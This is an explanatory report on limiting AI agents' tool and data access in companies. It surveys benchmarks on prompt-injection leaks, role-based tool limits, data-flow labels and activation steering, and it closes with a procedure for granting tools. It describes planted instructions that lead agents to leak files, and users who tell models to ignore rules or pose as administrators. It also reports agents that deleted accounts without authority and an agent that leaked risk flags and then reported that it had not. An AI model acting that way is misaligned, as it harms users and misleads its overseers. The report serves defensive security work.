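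In one task, the agent had to welcome two new employees using files their predecessors had left behind. The files held useful handover notes, but also passwords, health information and an API key, which is a code that lets software use a service. In another task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with a company called Volono Labs and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes included a reminder to decide whether to sue the company.

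The institutes tested three large models without naming them. Models A and B are closed, and Model C has open weights. Each model attempted every task ten times in each environment, making 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the results against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the meeting was on the right date, and others covered safety, such as whether any email to Volono Labs contained the internal reminder. If the agent never sent an email, the grader marked the safety criterion as not applicable, so an agent couldn't earn a good safety score by failing to do the work.

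Depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment, agents met 74 to 94 per cent of the correctness criteria and 80 to 100 per cent of the safety criteria. But one failure can be enough to disclose a password, and far fewer runs met every criterion. Adding up the institutes' counts for the 703 runs that finished within their limits gives these totals:

| Model | Fully correct | Fully safe, where safety could be judged | Both |
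|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

The agent did everything the user asked in 387 runs, but only 189 of those, slightly less than half, also met every safety criterion. A manager who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the safety failures in the other 198.

Model B was by far the safest, but its safety varied by task. It was fully safe in 119 of 120 runs of the Singapore tasks, but in only 60 of the 106 runs of the Korean tasks where safety could be judged. Most of the Korean tasks required the agent to turn internal material into something outsiders would read, such as a public help article based on customer support records.

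Agents usually recognised passwords and API keys as sensitive, but they had more trouble when sensitivity depended on who would see the information. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded to know the supplier's identity and prices. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models always handled the delivery query correctly but also always broke at least one safety criterion. The reorganisation plan is sensitive in the same way, because it contains nothing that looks like a password and an agent has to know who may read it.

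Agents sometimes broke rules they knew. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on the account, then listed the flags in its reply. It then reported that it had not revealed them. To find out what an agent disclosed, an administrator therefore needs a log of its tool calls and messages as well as the agent's summary.

The grading seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with the grader on 795 of 816 criteria in a sample. The exact percentages are less dependable. On the same six Singapore tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58 per cent of runs in one environment and 35 per cent in the other. The simulated users also made mistakes, such as inventing booking details, and in one task some agents identified it as a test.

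The agent needed both the meeting notes and email for the Volono Labs task, so taking away tools would not have solved the problem. The label check that Costa and colleagues built would have prevented the leak by stopping the agent from emailing Volono Labs once it had read the notes, but the user would then have had to release the summary, which was part of the agent's job.

### Rules in the prompt

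A company could instead tell the model exactly what each person may see. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 16,000 documents from a medical management dataset. The documents covered four roles, including doctors and HR managers, and the researchers defined four levels of access for each role. The model received a document and a question, and had to answer using only the fields the person asking was allowed to see.

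Two small open models disclosed restricted information in about 97 per cent of cases when given no rules. With the rules in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed it in 9.0 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2 per cent. When the user also told the model to ignore the rules or pretend that they were an administrator, Llama's rate rose to 14.0 per cent. Larger models would probably do better, but Sun and colleagues cite OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of role-based access, as evidence that language models handle complex permissions poorly.

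Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at an invented company. In one scenario, a user got some ordinary support, then claimed that a manager had approved deleting several accounts. When the agent had administrator tools in its list, it deleted accounts in 23 of 60 trials. In another scenario, a user demanded a $1,200 refund, and the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials when it should have passed the request to someone senior. The agents' only guidance in these trials was hints in the tools' descriptions, so some may not have understood the rule they were breaking.

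### One role at a time

The alternative that Stettler and colleagues tested is a product of Skilder, their employer. An agent using it starts with no business tools, only a list of the roles available in that session. When it picks a role, Skilder's server sends the role's instructions and tools. Every later call goes through the server, which refuses any tool outside the roles the agent has picked. A session for support staff doesn't offer the administrator role, so a user can't persuade the agent to pick it.

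The researchers compared this with a flat list of every tool and with a team in which a coordinator passes work to specialist agents. The company had 15 tools and four roles. There were 13 scenarios, which each model attempted five or ten times under each arrangement. This is the percentage of trials that passed:

| Type of scenario | Flat list | Specialist agents | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within limits | 31.3 | 96.7 | 90.4 |
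| Following company procedure | 68.9 | 33.3 | 68.9 |
| Work that crosses departments | 75.0 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary support tasks | 95.4 | 87.9 | 82.5 |

The first row makes the models' behaviour with the flat list look worse than it was. It counts all 60 trials of the account deletion scenario as failures because the administrator tools were visible, even though the agents behaved safely in 35 of them. Counting behaviour alone would raise the figure from 31 to about 46 per cent. The specialist agents' score also depended on the researchers removing specialists that the user's role shouldn't have access to. When the administrator specialist remained available, an account deletion went through in 3 of 60 trials.

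Skilder's server capped refunds at $500 for the support role, and no larger refund went through. Only one agent tried to exceed the cap, so the trials barely tested it. In nine other trials, the agent gave the customer a partial refund of $500 that nobody had requested, so the cap limited the cost of a bad decision but didn't prevent it.

One experiment separated the effect of enforcement from that of Skilder's roles. Company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket, offered a longer subscription and then offered a credit. Without enforcement, agents paid refunds too early in 9 of 30 trials with the flat list, 18 with specialists and 5 with Skilder. Adding a check outside the model that rejected early refunds reduced the number to zero with both the flat list and Skilder. Agents using the flat list with the check also completed the whole task most often, in 27 of 30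 trials, compared with 24 for Skilder. A company could therefore prevent early refunds by adding a check to the tools it already has.

Agents did worse on ordinary support tasks when they had to pick roles. They passed 198 of 240 trials with Skilder and 229 with the flat list. Most of the difference came from two cheaper models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to complete the extra steps. The other four models passed 157 of 160 trials with Skilder and 159 with the flat list. With 15 tools, Skilder also uses more tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) than the flat list. The two use about the same number with 30 tools, and with 225 tools a simple customer lookup took 9,084 tokens with Skilder and 51,330 with the flat list.

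### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

A role still exposes all its tools for every task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes to work out at each step which tools the agent should see. Every tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Risky tools also list facts that a trusted source must confirm first. If F is the set of tools that could come next on the best route to the goal, A(t) the facts that tool t needs confirmed, and S the facts established so far, the agent sees:

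V = {t in F : t is low risk, or A(t) ⊆ S}

If Eli asks for a summary of an email, the sending tool never appears, because the goal doesn't require it. If he asks for a reply, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The system gives each step a score, adds a penalty for risk, and chooses the route with the lowest total. The company can raise or lower the risk penalty.

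The test used 100 invented tools and 182 tasks. The researchers first ran it with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool:

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tokens per task, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Any tool that could run at that point | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
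| The next tools on the shortest route | 25% | 100% | 1,252 |
| The next tools, with the risk and confirmation rules | 0% | 100% | 1,350 |

The researchers then compared the last two methods using seven real models, including Claude Opus 4. Every model's rate fell from 25 per cent to zero. Results from different models are rarely this uniform, but here they followed from the test's design. In 20 of the 80 tasks used for the attacks, the shortest route exposed the dangerous tool too early. Where the service allowed it, the test also forced the model to choose a tool, so it couldn't refuse. The 25 per cent therefore reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks, and is a poor guide to how often a real model would obey an attacker.

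The zero success rate for attacks depends on two settings. When the penalty for risk was too low, the system blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool. When the researchers let planted text mark a fact as confirmed, attacks again succeeded 25 per cent of the time.

Even with the right settings, Eli's agent could still leak the reorganisation plan. He writes to strangers whose addresses are genuine, so the recipient check would pass and the agent would get the sending tool. The method doesn't check the content of the message, so text planted in a prospect's email could lead the agent to include the plan in its reply.

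### Following data between tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control. SEAgent tracks how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels describing, for example, how sensitive its actions are and whether its results are personal or come from an unfiltered source. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of forbidden patterns.

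One of its rules forbids an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. If Dana's agent opened the salary records, it could not use the email tool for the rest of that request, even to send a message that didn't contain the salaries. Another rule forbids an agent from making moderately or highly sensitive changes after it has read unfiltered material from outside.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues also used, 39.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart from one another, reduced this to 0.8 per cent, and SEAgent reduced it to zero. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The researchers added attacks to InjecAgent that planted text in a database the agent searched, and 43 to 55 per cent of these succeeded against IsolateGPT when the text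 reached its planning component.

To measure how much legitimate work SEAgent disrupted, Ji and colleagues used a third benchmark, API-Bank, a set of everyday tasks that need one or more tools. SEAgent chose the right calls about as often as the unprotected agent, took about as long, and wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia, which counted as an unfiltered source, before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory switched on, average accuracy was 68.3 per cent, against 73.0 for the unprotected agent, and most tasks took nearly 6 seconds instead of 2.

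These drawbacks would probably be greater for Eli. His agent reads strangers' websites and then emails those strangers, which the second rule forbids if the company labels email as a sensitive action. API-Bank may contain few tasks like that. Costa and colleagues measured completed work on AgentDojo, where their label checks halved what an ordinary agent could finish. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo only to count attacks. They also ran tasks involving several agents but didn't enforce SEAgent's rules in them, so we can't tell from those good results how much legitimate work the rules would block.

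### Roles, tasks and forbidden combinations together

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, describes a system that gives an agent a permission only if the permission meets three conditions. It must be within the department's ceiling. A classifier, a model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs, must predict a need for it. Finally, it must not be ruled out by a list of forbidden combinations, which is much like the ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' elastic proposal.

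The workshop paper didn't test how well this works, but it supplied 600 invented tasks for a fictional software company with six departments and 15 permissions. Writing the tasks helped check the company's policy. In the first version, 46 tasks needed a permission their department wasn't allowed to have, usually because the policy had overlooked a normal part of someone's job. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced the number to three.

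In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) then tested the design on 100 of the tasks. The classifier was a small language model that took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics chip. The score was the share of the total permission weight that the system removed, compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. The riskiest permissions had a weight of 3, and the others had a weight of 2 or 1.

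| Controls in use | Weighted access removed | Tasks left without a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Basing permissions on the task removed far more unnecessary access than basing them on the role, but it left almost a quarter of tasks without a permission they needed. These mistakes also raise the score, which counts every permission removed, needed or not, so a system that denied everything would score 100 per cent. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lack a needed permission and that the permissions granted should have at least 90 per cent precision. No version of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld needed permissions in fewer tasks, 11 per cent, but it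 granted unnecessary ones in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small classifier at the same thresholds.

The ban on certain pairs of permissions had no effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan applied the ban directly to the department ceilings to see what it would do if an attacker got past the classifier. It removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the weighted access in three departments and none in the other three. It also blocked 6 per cent of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22 per cent in security and 31 per cent in data analysis. Nearly all of these tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second permission would have allowed them, but nobody has tested one.

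The exemptions are a bigger problem for Eli's company. One rule forbids an agent from both reading the database and emailing outsiders, but it exempts four departments that normally need to do both. One of these is customer success, the fictional company's closest equivalent to sales, so Eli would almost certainly be exempt too. A rule against a dangerous combination gives the least protection in departments like Eli's, whose work requires that combination.

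These tests included no running agents or attacks, so the 84.4 per cent measures access removed, not the share of attacks the system would stop.

### Steering the model from inside

All of these controls restrict what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. Sun and colleagues' system, Permit, instead changes the model's internal calculations while it writes an answer. It is meant for cases where the restricted material is already in the context.

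A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Sun and colleagues compared these with and without a permission rule in the prompt, and found that the rule shifted them in a few consistent directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in those shifts. Permit learns a small set of such directions and an adjustment for each level of access. If h is a hidden state and R a matrix that picks out those directions, the model continues with:

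h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z), where z = Rh and z′ = Wz + b

Training determines W and b for each level of access, and α controls how strong the change is. If α is too low, the model still leaks, and if it is too high, the model also withholds permitted facts.

Sun and colleagues compared Permit with rules in the prompt and with ControlNet, an earlier method that also adjusts hidden states. Answer quality, scored from 0 to 1, measures how accurately and completely an answer gives the permitted facts.

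| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama 3.1 8B: quality | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen2.5 7B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

Permit barely slowed the models down. When users tried to persuade Llama to break the rules, it leaked in 1.0 per cent of cases with Permit and 14.0 per cent with the rules in the prompt.

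This could help when two people are allowed to read different parts of the same document. If Eli were allowed to know how many posts the plan would cut but not whose posts they are, Permit could in principle let his agent answer from the full text. The company could get the same result more reliably with a tool that returns only the number, but somebody would have to build a separate tool for each kind of question.

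There are several reasons not to rely on Permit alone. It leaked in some cases, even though the attacks were simple and not designed to defeat it. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend it as an addition to ordinary access control. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company doesn't have when it buys ChatGPT or Claude. The dataset had about 3,000 questions and answers for each level of access, and a company would need examples based on its own documents. The experiment tested only answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether an agent with tools might write a careful answer but still attach the whole document to an email.

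### Who built the tests

The two institutes evaluated models as outsiders, but the developers of all five control systems tested their own work. Ji and colleagues at least used attacks and tasks that other researchers had written, and Sun and colleagues adapted an existing dataset. The developers of Skilder, capability minimisation and Noyan's design created their own test tasks. This makes it easier for a system to succeed, because the same people decide what a dangerous request looks like and how to label the tools. Noyan based both the forbidden combinations and the correct answers on one policy document.

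The invented companies are also much tidier than a real one. The researchers chose every tool and knew what it could do. Nobody had to work out why a folder from 2022 was open to all staff, or whether a connector that was read-only last month can now write. Permission mistakes like these would make the controls leak more and block more legitimate work than they did in the tests.

Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Current models would probably fall for fewer of the attacks, so a company's unprotected agents may resist them better today than those in the studies did. Current models may also be better at picking roles and recovering from refusals, which would make enforcement less disruptive. The cap on refunds should hold with any model, because the server checks the amount.

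None of these experiments gave two employees different tools and let both their agents read the same confidential file. Researchers could do this with a few dozen simulated employees and one shared folder. They could restrict some agents' tools, attack all the agents, and count the leaks and the legitimate tasks that failed. They could then restrict access to the folder instead and compare the results.

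## How should an organisation decide which agents get which tools?

Nobody has yet tested tool policies on employees who share files, so a company has to work out the risk from what it knows about its own agents and folders. Administrators usually start with people and ask what sales or HR needs. At Dana and Eli's company it works better to start with the data, because most of the agents that could leak the reorganisation plan belong to people nobody thinks of as handling HR's secrets. The procedure has five steps:

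1. List every agent and the credential it uses for each tool.
2. Group the company's data by how much harm its disclosure would do.
3. List who can read each group, including agents with accounts of their own.
4. Find every agent that combines sensitive data, untrusted content and an outbound channel.
5. For each agent found, remove one of those three things, reduce the number of people who can read the data, or require approval.

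### Listing the agents

Many companies would struggle with the first step. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

OpenAI recommends recording each agent's owner, its business purpose, the data and systems it can reach, and the actions it can take. At the invented company, four entries on the list matter most:

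- **Dana's assistant** uses Dana's credential and has no live web access or outside email.
- **Eli's assistant** uses Eli's credential and has both.
- **The leave agent**, which Dana built for all staff, still runs on Dana's account.
- **The sales report agent** runs every night. It reads customer records, looks up news about large customers on the web, and emails a report to sales managers. It uses the account of an analyst who left in June, which IT kept open so that the report wouldn't stop. That account can also open the reorganisation plan.

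### Sorting the data and counting its readers

To judge harm, OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards. The company might sort its data like this, assuming that everyone in sales has an unrestricted agent:

| Data | Harm if outsiders got it | People who should be able to read it | Of those, people whose agents have an outbound channel |
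|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Severe and permanent | 12 | 0 |
| Reorganisation plan | Severe until the company announces it | 300 | At least 260 |
| Customer records | Serious | 60 | 60 |
| Leave policies | Slight | Everyone | No need to count |

The list of agents changes three of these rows. Everyone in the company can ask the leave agent questions, and it has Dana's access, so in effect everyone can read the salaries. The sales report agent is one more reader of the plan and the customer records, and it has email and web access.

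For the plan, the fourth step therefore finds at least 261 agents. It doesn't find the leave agent, which can't send anything outside, so the company also needs the third step.

For the two most harmful groups, the company should also flag any agent that has the data and an outbound channel, even if it never reads a stranger's text, because it could still attach the wrong file to an email.

### Deciding what to remove

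Reducing the number of readers is a good first step, because it protects the plan from people as well as agents. Suppose HR finds that only 90 of the 300 still need the plan, of whom 40 are restricted users and 50, including Eli, are not. HR removes access for the other 210 and for the departed analyst's account. This cuts the number of agents that could leak the plan from 261 to 50 without taking a tool away from anyone.

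The company could then take outbound tools away from those 50 agents, but Eli needs those tools for work. It could instead give employees different agents for different tasks. Everyone would keep a general assistant that uses their own credential and has no outbound channel, and would also get a web assistant that can't open company files. Tools for writing to outsiders would go to single-purpose agents, which would have their own accounts with limited access.

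Eli would use a prospecting agent whose account can't open HR's folder. The agent would still combine customer records, strangers' websites and email, so it needs tighter limits. Once Eli picks a customer in the customer database, the tool server gives the agent only that customer's record, lets it open only that customer's website, and sends email only to the address in the record. If the website contains planted instructions, the worst leak they could cause is an email sending the customer its own record, including any unflattering notes the sales team keeps. ChatGPT lets the builder of an agent limit email to one domain, but the company would probably need its own tool to change the limit for each customer.

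The sales report agent gets its own account and loses web access. It could still read untrusted text, because customer records can contain whatever a stranger typed into a web form, as in ForcedLeak. The mail server therefore accepts messages from the agent only if they go to a fixed list of sales managers.

These are the resulting grants:

| Agent | Credential | What it can read | What it can do without approval | What needs approval | When the grant ends |
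|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's assistant | Dana's | Everything Dana can open | Draft text for Dana | Changes to records that other people can open | When Dana changes jobs |
| Eli's assistant | Eli's | Everything Eli can open | Draft text for Eli | Changes to records that other people can open | When Eli changes jobs |
| Eli's prospecting agent | Its own | One customer's record and website, and product information | Email the address in that record | Attachments | When Eli leaves sales |
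| Leave agent | Its own for policies, the employee's for leave balances | Leave policies and that employee's balance | Answer the employee in private | It has no other actions | After a year, unless Dana renews it |
| Sales report agent | Its own | Customer records | Email a fixed list of sales managers | New recipients | After six months, unless its new owner renews it |

Dana's assistant reads CVs and requests from staff, any of which could contain planted instructions. It needs approval to change a shared record. Otherwise, it could copy salaries into a request that the intern can open, much as ServiceNow's agents copied one ticket into another. Neither general assistant can post in channels, so the company doesn't have to work out what every member of a channel may read.

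### Comparing two policies

OpenAI defines three measures for comparing ways to deploy an agent. The reachable surface covers which systems and data are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

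The company's original policy restricted Dana and left Eli alone. The new one splits the work between agents. For Eli, they compare like this:

| Measure | Restricting by person | Splitting the work between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The plan, all customer records, any website and any email address | General assistant: the plan and all customer records, but no outside destination. Prospecting agent: one customer's record, website and address |
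| Effective blast radius | A stranger gets the plan or the whole customer database | A customer gets its own record or an embarrassing email |
| Maximum completed effect | The agent emails the plan to anyone | The agent emails one customer, without attachments |

The measures can change separately. Suppose the company kept its original policy but required Eli to approve every outside email. The reachable surface would stay the same. For email, the maximum completed effect would shrink to a draft. The effective blast radius would shrink only to the extent that Eli caught bad drafts, and the agent could still leak the plan through a web address without approval.

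The figures for the split policy hold only if the administrator has not missed any of the general assistant's outbound channels, such as the one EchoLeak used.

The split policy also makes some ordinary work harder. Suppose Eli wants to know which of his customers were in the news this week. No single agent can both read his customer list and search the web, so he would have to copy the names from one agent to the other. Once he is used to doing that, he may paste in something he shouldn't.

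### Should a restriction follow the person, the data or the session?

Restricting people is the easiest option to set up and explain. It works for the salaries, because all 12 people who should read them are restricted users. It fails for the plan, because one unrestricted reader keeps a channel open for everyone.

A rule attached to the data can stop every agent from opening a file. This suits material that no agent needs, such as records of a harassment investigation. It does not suit the plan, because Dana's agent has to read it.

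In principle, restricting the session fits the plan best. Eli's agent could email customers all morning and would lose that ability only after it opened the plan. But in Costa and colleagues' tests, label checks of this kind halved the work an ordinary agent completed. A company that buys its assistant also can't add these checks itself.

Giving each employee several agents is a crude way to get some of the same benefit. The company fixes in advance which sessions may hold the plan and which may send email, so nothing has to track labels. Copilot Studio's data policies can already enforce this for the agents people build. The administrator should still restrict people where a small, stable group holds the data, and use session labels if the vendor offers them.

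### Who should approve a grant?

A central security team can see that a sales tool and an HR folder are dangerous together. The sales manager probably can't, because HR doesn't tell sales about every folder it shares. But the central team doesn't know what selling involves. Even Noyan, writing a policy for an invented company, at first overlooked normal parts of people's jobs. Real administrators writing rules for departments they have never worked in would probably make the same mistake.

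In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. The security chief should be responsible for the limits, including what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara adds that an agent shouldn't be in production if the organisation can't name its owner.

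Few companies could meet that standard now. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15 per cent of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

At Eli's company, the sales manager could approve any tool that leaves the results of the fourth step unchanged, such as a calendar connector that can only read. A request would go to the central team if it gave an agent the last of the three dangerous properties, or gave a new reader access to the plan or the salaries. HR, which owns those folders, would also have to agree. Most requests would never reach the central team, so it would have time to read the rest.

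Some companies would leave the decision to software. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26 per cent of the IT and security decision-makers Illumio surveyed were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access without supervision. Revoking access this way is fairly safe, since someone loses an hour's work if the AI makes a mistake. Granting it is riskier, because an attacker who can't get Eli's agent to send the plan may be able to get the approving agent to widen the permissions of Eli's agent.

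### Blocking an action or asking first

An approval request is a compromise in which the agent keeps the tool but a person decides whether it is used. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff at the American standards agency, warns that agents that ask too often teach people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares this to attacks in which criminals send an employee repeated login prompts until the employee accepts one.

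NIST's staff offer no measurements for agents. The best available ones come from Anthropic's coding agent, where users approved nearly every request and testers let through most of the dangerous commands planted among them. Office workers might read more carefully, but they would still struggle to catch rare attacks among so many requests. If Eli had to approve each outside email his agent sent, 40 emails a day over 220 working days would mean 8,800 requests a year. Even if ten of those were attacks, he would have to spot one bad request in every 880.

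Surapani and colleagues describe a system that refuses first and asks afterwards. A user tells a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to go to an outside address. The system handles it like this:

1. It gives the agent permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The agent reads the invitations, and the system marks their text as untrusted.
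3. The agent tries to look up the salary. The system refuses, because the HR system is outside the task and the idea came from untrusted text.
4. The agent tries to email the outside address. The system refuses again, because the user never gave it permission to send anything.
5. The user sees what the system blocked, and can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or allow a narrower version.

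The system doesn't have to recognise the planted line as an attack. The request is also more useful to the user than "allow this action?", because it shows the destination, the data involved and the text that prompted it. OpenAI likewise wants reviewers to see the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

Where the company puts the check affects what it can detect. A check at the mail server receives a valid token and an outside address, so it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A check beside the agent can detect that an invitation prompted the message, but a second agent might call the mail server without passing through that check. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

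OpenAI's checklist requires an independent check before an agent contacts customers. In Eli's case, the mail server can do this by comparing the recipient with the customer record. A person making that comparison 8,800 times a year could lose concentration. Attachments are rarer and harder for a rule to judge, so they are worth Eli's time. If he sends two a week, he can open and review each one.

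His approval doesn't protect the company from Eli himself, though. If an agent needed to send the plan outside, perhaps to the company's lawyers, someone in HR should approve it.

### Do restrictions push staff towards unapproved tools?

If the company's assistant can't search the web and read a file together, Eli may paste the file into one that can. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards "less governed alternatives". Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) says workarounds and unapproved tools often result when security teams react late to decisions made at the top. Both companies sell to the organisations they are advising, and neither measured the effect.

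In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 54 per cent of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unapproved agents, but this doesn't show that restrictions were the cause. People also use unapproved tools because the company hasn't supplied any, or because they already pay for one at home. A researcher could separate these causes by restricting tools for some teams and not others, then comparing how much company data each group sent to outside AI services.

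The risk is plausible enough to affect how a company introduces restrictions. It can supply the web assistant on the same day it removes web access from the general one. When it blocks something, it can tell the employee which rule applied and what would justify an exception, as OpenAI recommends. If one team requests more and more exceptions, the policy probably overlooks part of that team's work. If a heavily restricted team requests none, the administrator should find out whether its members are using other tools instead.

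### What companies do at present

Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks inside a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets and published the results in October 2026. Zorz reports that 70 per cent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

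A respondent could answer yes after letting an agent close routine support tickets, so the 70 per cent doesn't mean that most companies have given up human approval. It also isn't necessarily a bad sign, given how little people notice when they approve everything. The 49 per cent is more worrying, because if a company removes approval without keeping a complete log, nobody checks the action beforehand or can reconstruct it afterwards. The survey coverage doesn't show how many companies do this. If the percentages cover the same respondents, it must be at least 21 per cent, since the 70 per cent and the 51 per cent without a complete log add up to 121.

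Respondents also seemed to value limits more than they used them. According to Lagonsin, 69 per cent agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25 per cent named explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls. Nandakumara attributes this to companies not wanting to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits from this finding because its products enforce limits.

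A smaller survey found a similar gap. Cequence, another security vendor, reports that 94 per cent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave their agents least-privilege access. TechInformed says the survey covered 202 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

Some companies have become more cautious about letting agents act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems on the strength of automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, was 75 per cent in July and 56 per cent in August. This is a large drop for one month, and differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of it. The drop is consistent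 with Illumio's result, which covered every kind of decision and compared companies with their own practice a year before.

### Keeping the grants correct

A good set of grants goes out of date as people change jobs. Suppose Eli moves to HR under the original policy. The administrator gives him the HR role, but roles in ChatGPT and Claude are cumulative, so he keeps his sales tools until somebody removes the old role. HR then lets him open the salary records, which makes him the first person who can read them and also has an agent with outside email. Forgetting to remove the old role would do less harm under the split policy, because the prospecting agent's account can't open HR's folders, whoever is using it.

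An annual review would catch this months late, so the company should repeat the third and fourth steps whenever someone gains access to a sensitive folder, someone changes roles, or a connector gains a new action. Software can count the agents that could send out the salaries and alert the administrator when that number rises above zero.

Scheduled agents are a particular problem when their builders leave. Microsoft's preview policy for forgotten agent identities acts after 60 days without activity, so it would not apply to the sales report agent, which runs every night. IT left the analyst's account open because closing it would have stopped the report. The organisation should move such an agent to its own account and find it a new owner before the builder's last day.

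Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. It describes a team that quickly sets up an agent by giving it a broad read-only role. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more access than the agent needs and never reviews that decision. Microsoft advises putting a time limit on the extra permissions instead of creating a new identity for every task.

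The company also has to know it can take access away. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent may already have passed a valid token to another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work in progress. In a drill, the administrator could stop the sales report agent halfway through a run, revoke its access, and then try its old token on the customer database every few minutes. If tokens last an hour and the database doesn't check for revocation, someone who stole a token could keep reading customer records for up to an hour after it was revoked. Microsoft also recommends practising recovery, such as reversing a batch of changes an agent made by mistake.

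Finally, the company should test combinations of permissions as well as list them, as OpenAI recommends. The administrator could put a harmless file containing a distinctive phrase in HR's folder, plant instructions on a test website to send the phrase to an outside test address, and ask Eli's agents to research the site. If the phrase arrives, the list of outbound channels is incomplete.

### What NIST and OWASP recommend

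NIST has published no final guidance on which tools agents should have. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre sought comments until 2 April on how companies should identify agents, authorise them and keep records of what they do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

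NIST's advice so far comes in blog posts. The first, published in August, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it. Employees shouldn't share their passwords with agents, and credentials should be short-lived and narrow in scope. An agent that runs on an employee's computer should work inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October, and the centre plans an online resource hub and further publications.

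On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, says they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are written for government agencies and cloud providers, but a company could use them to plan its revocation drill.

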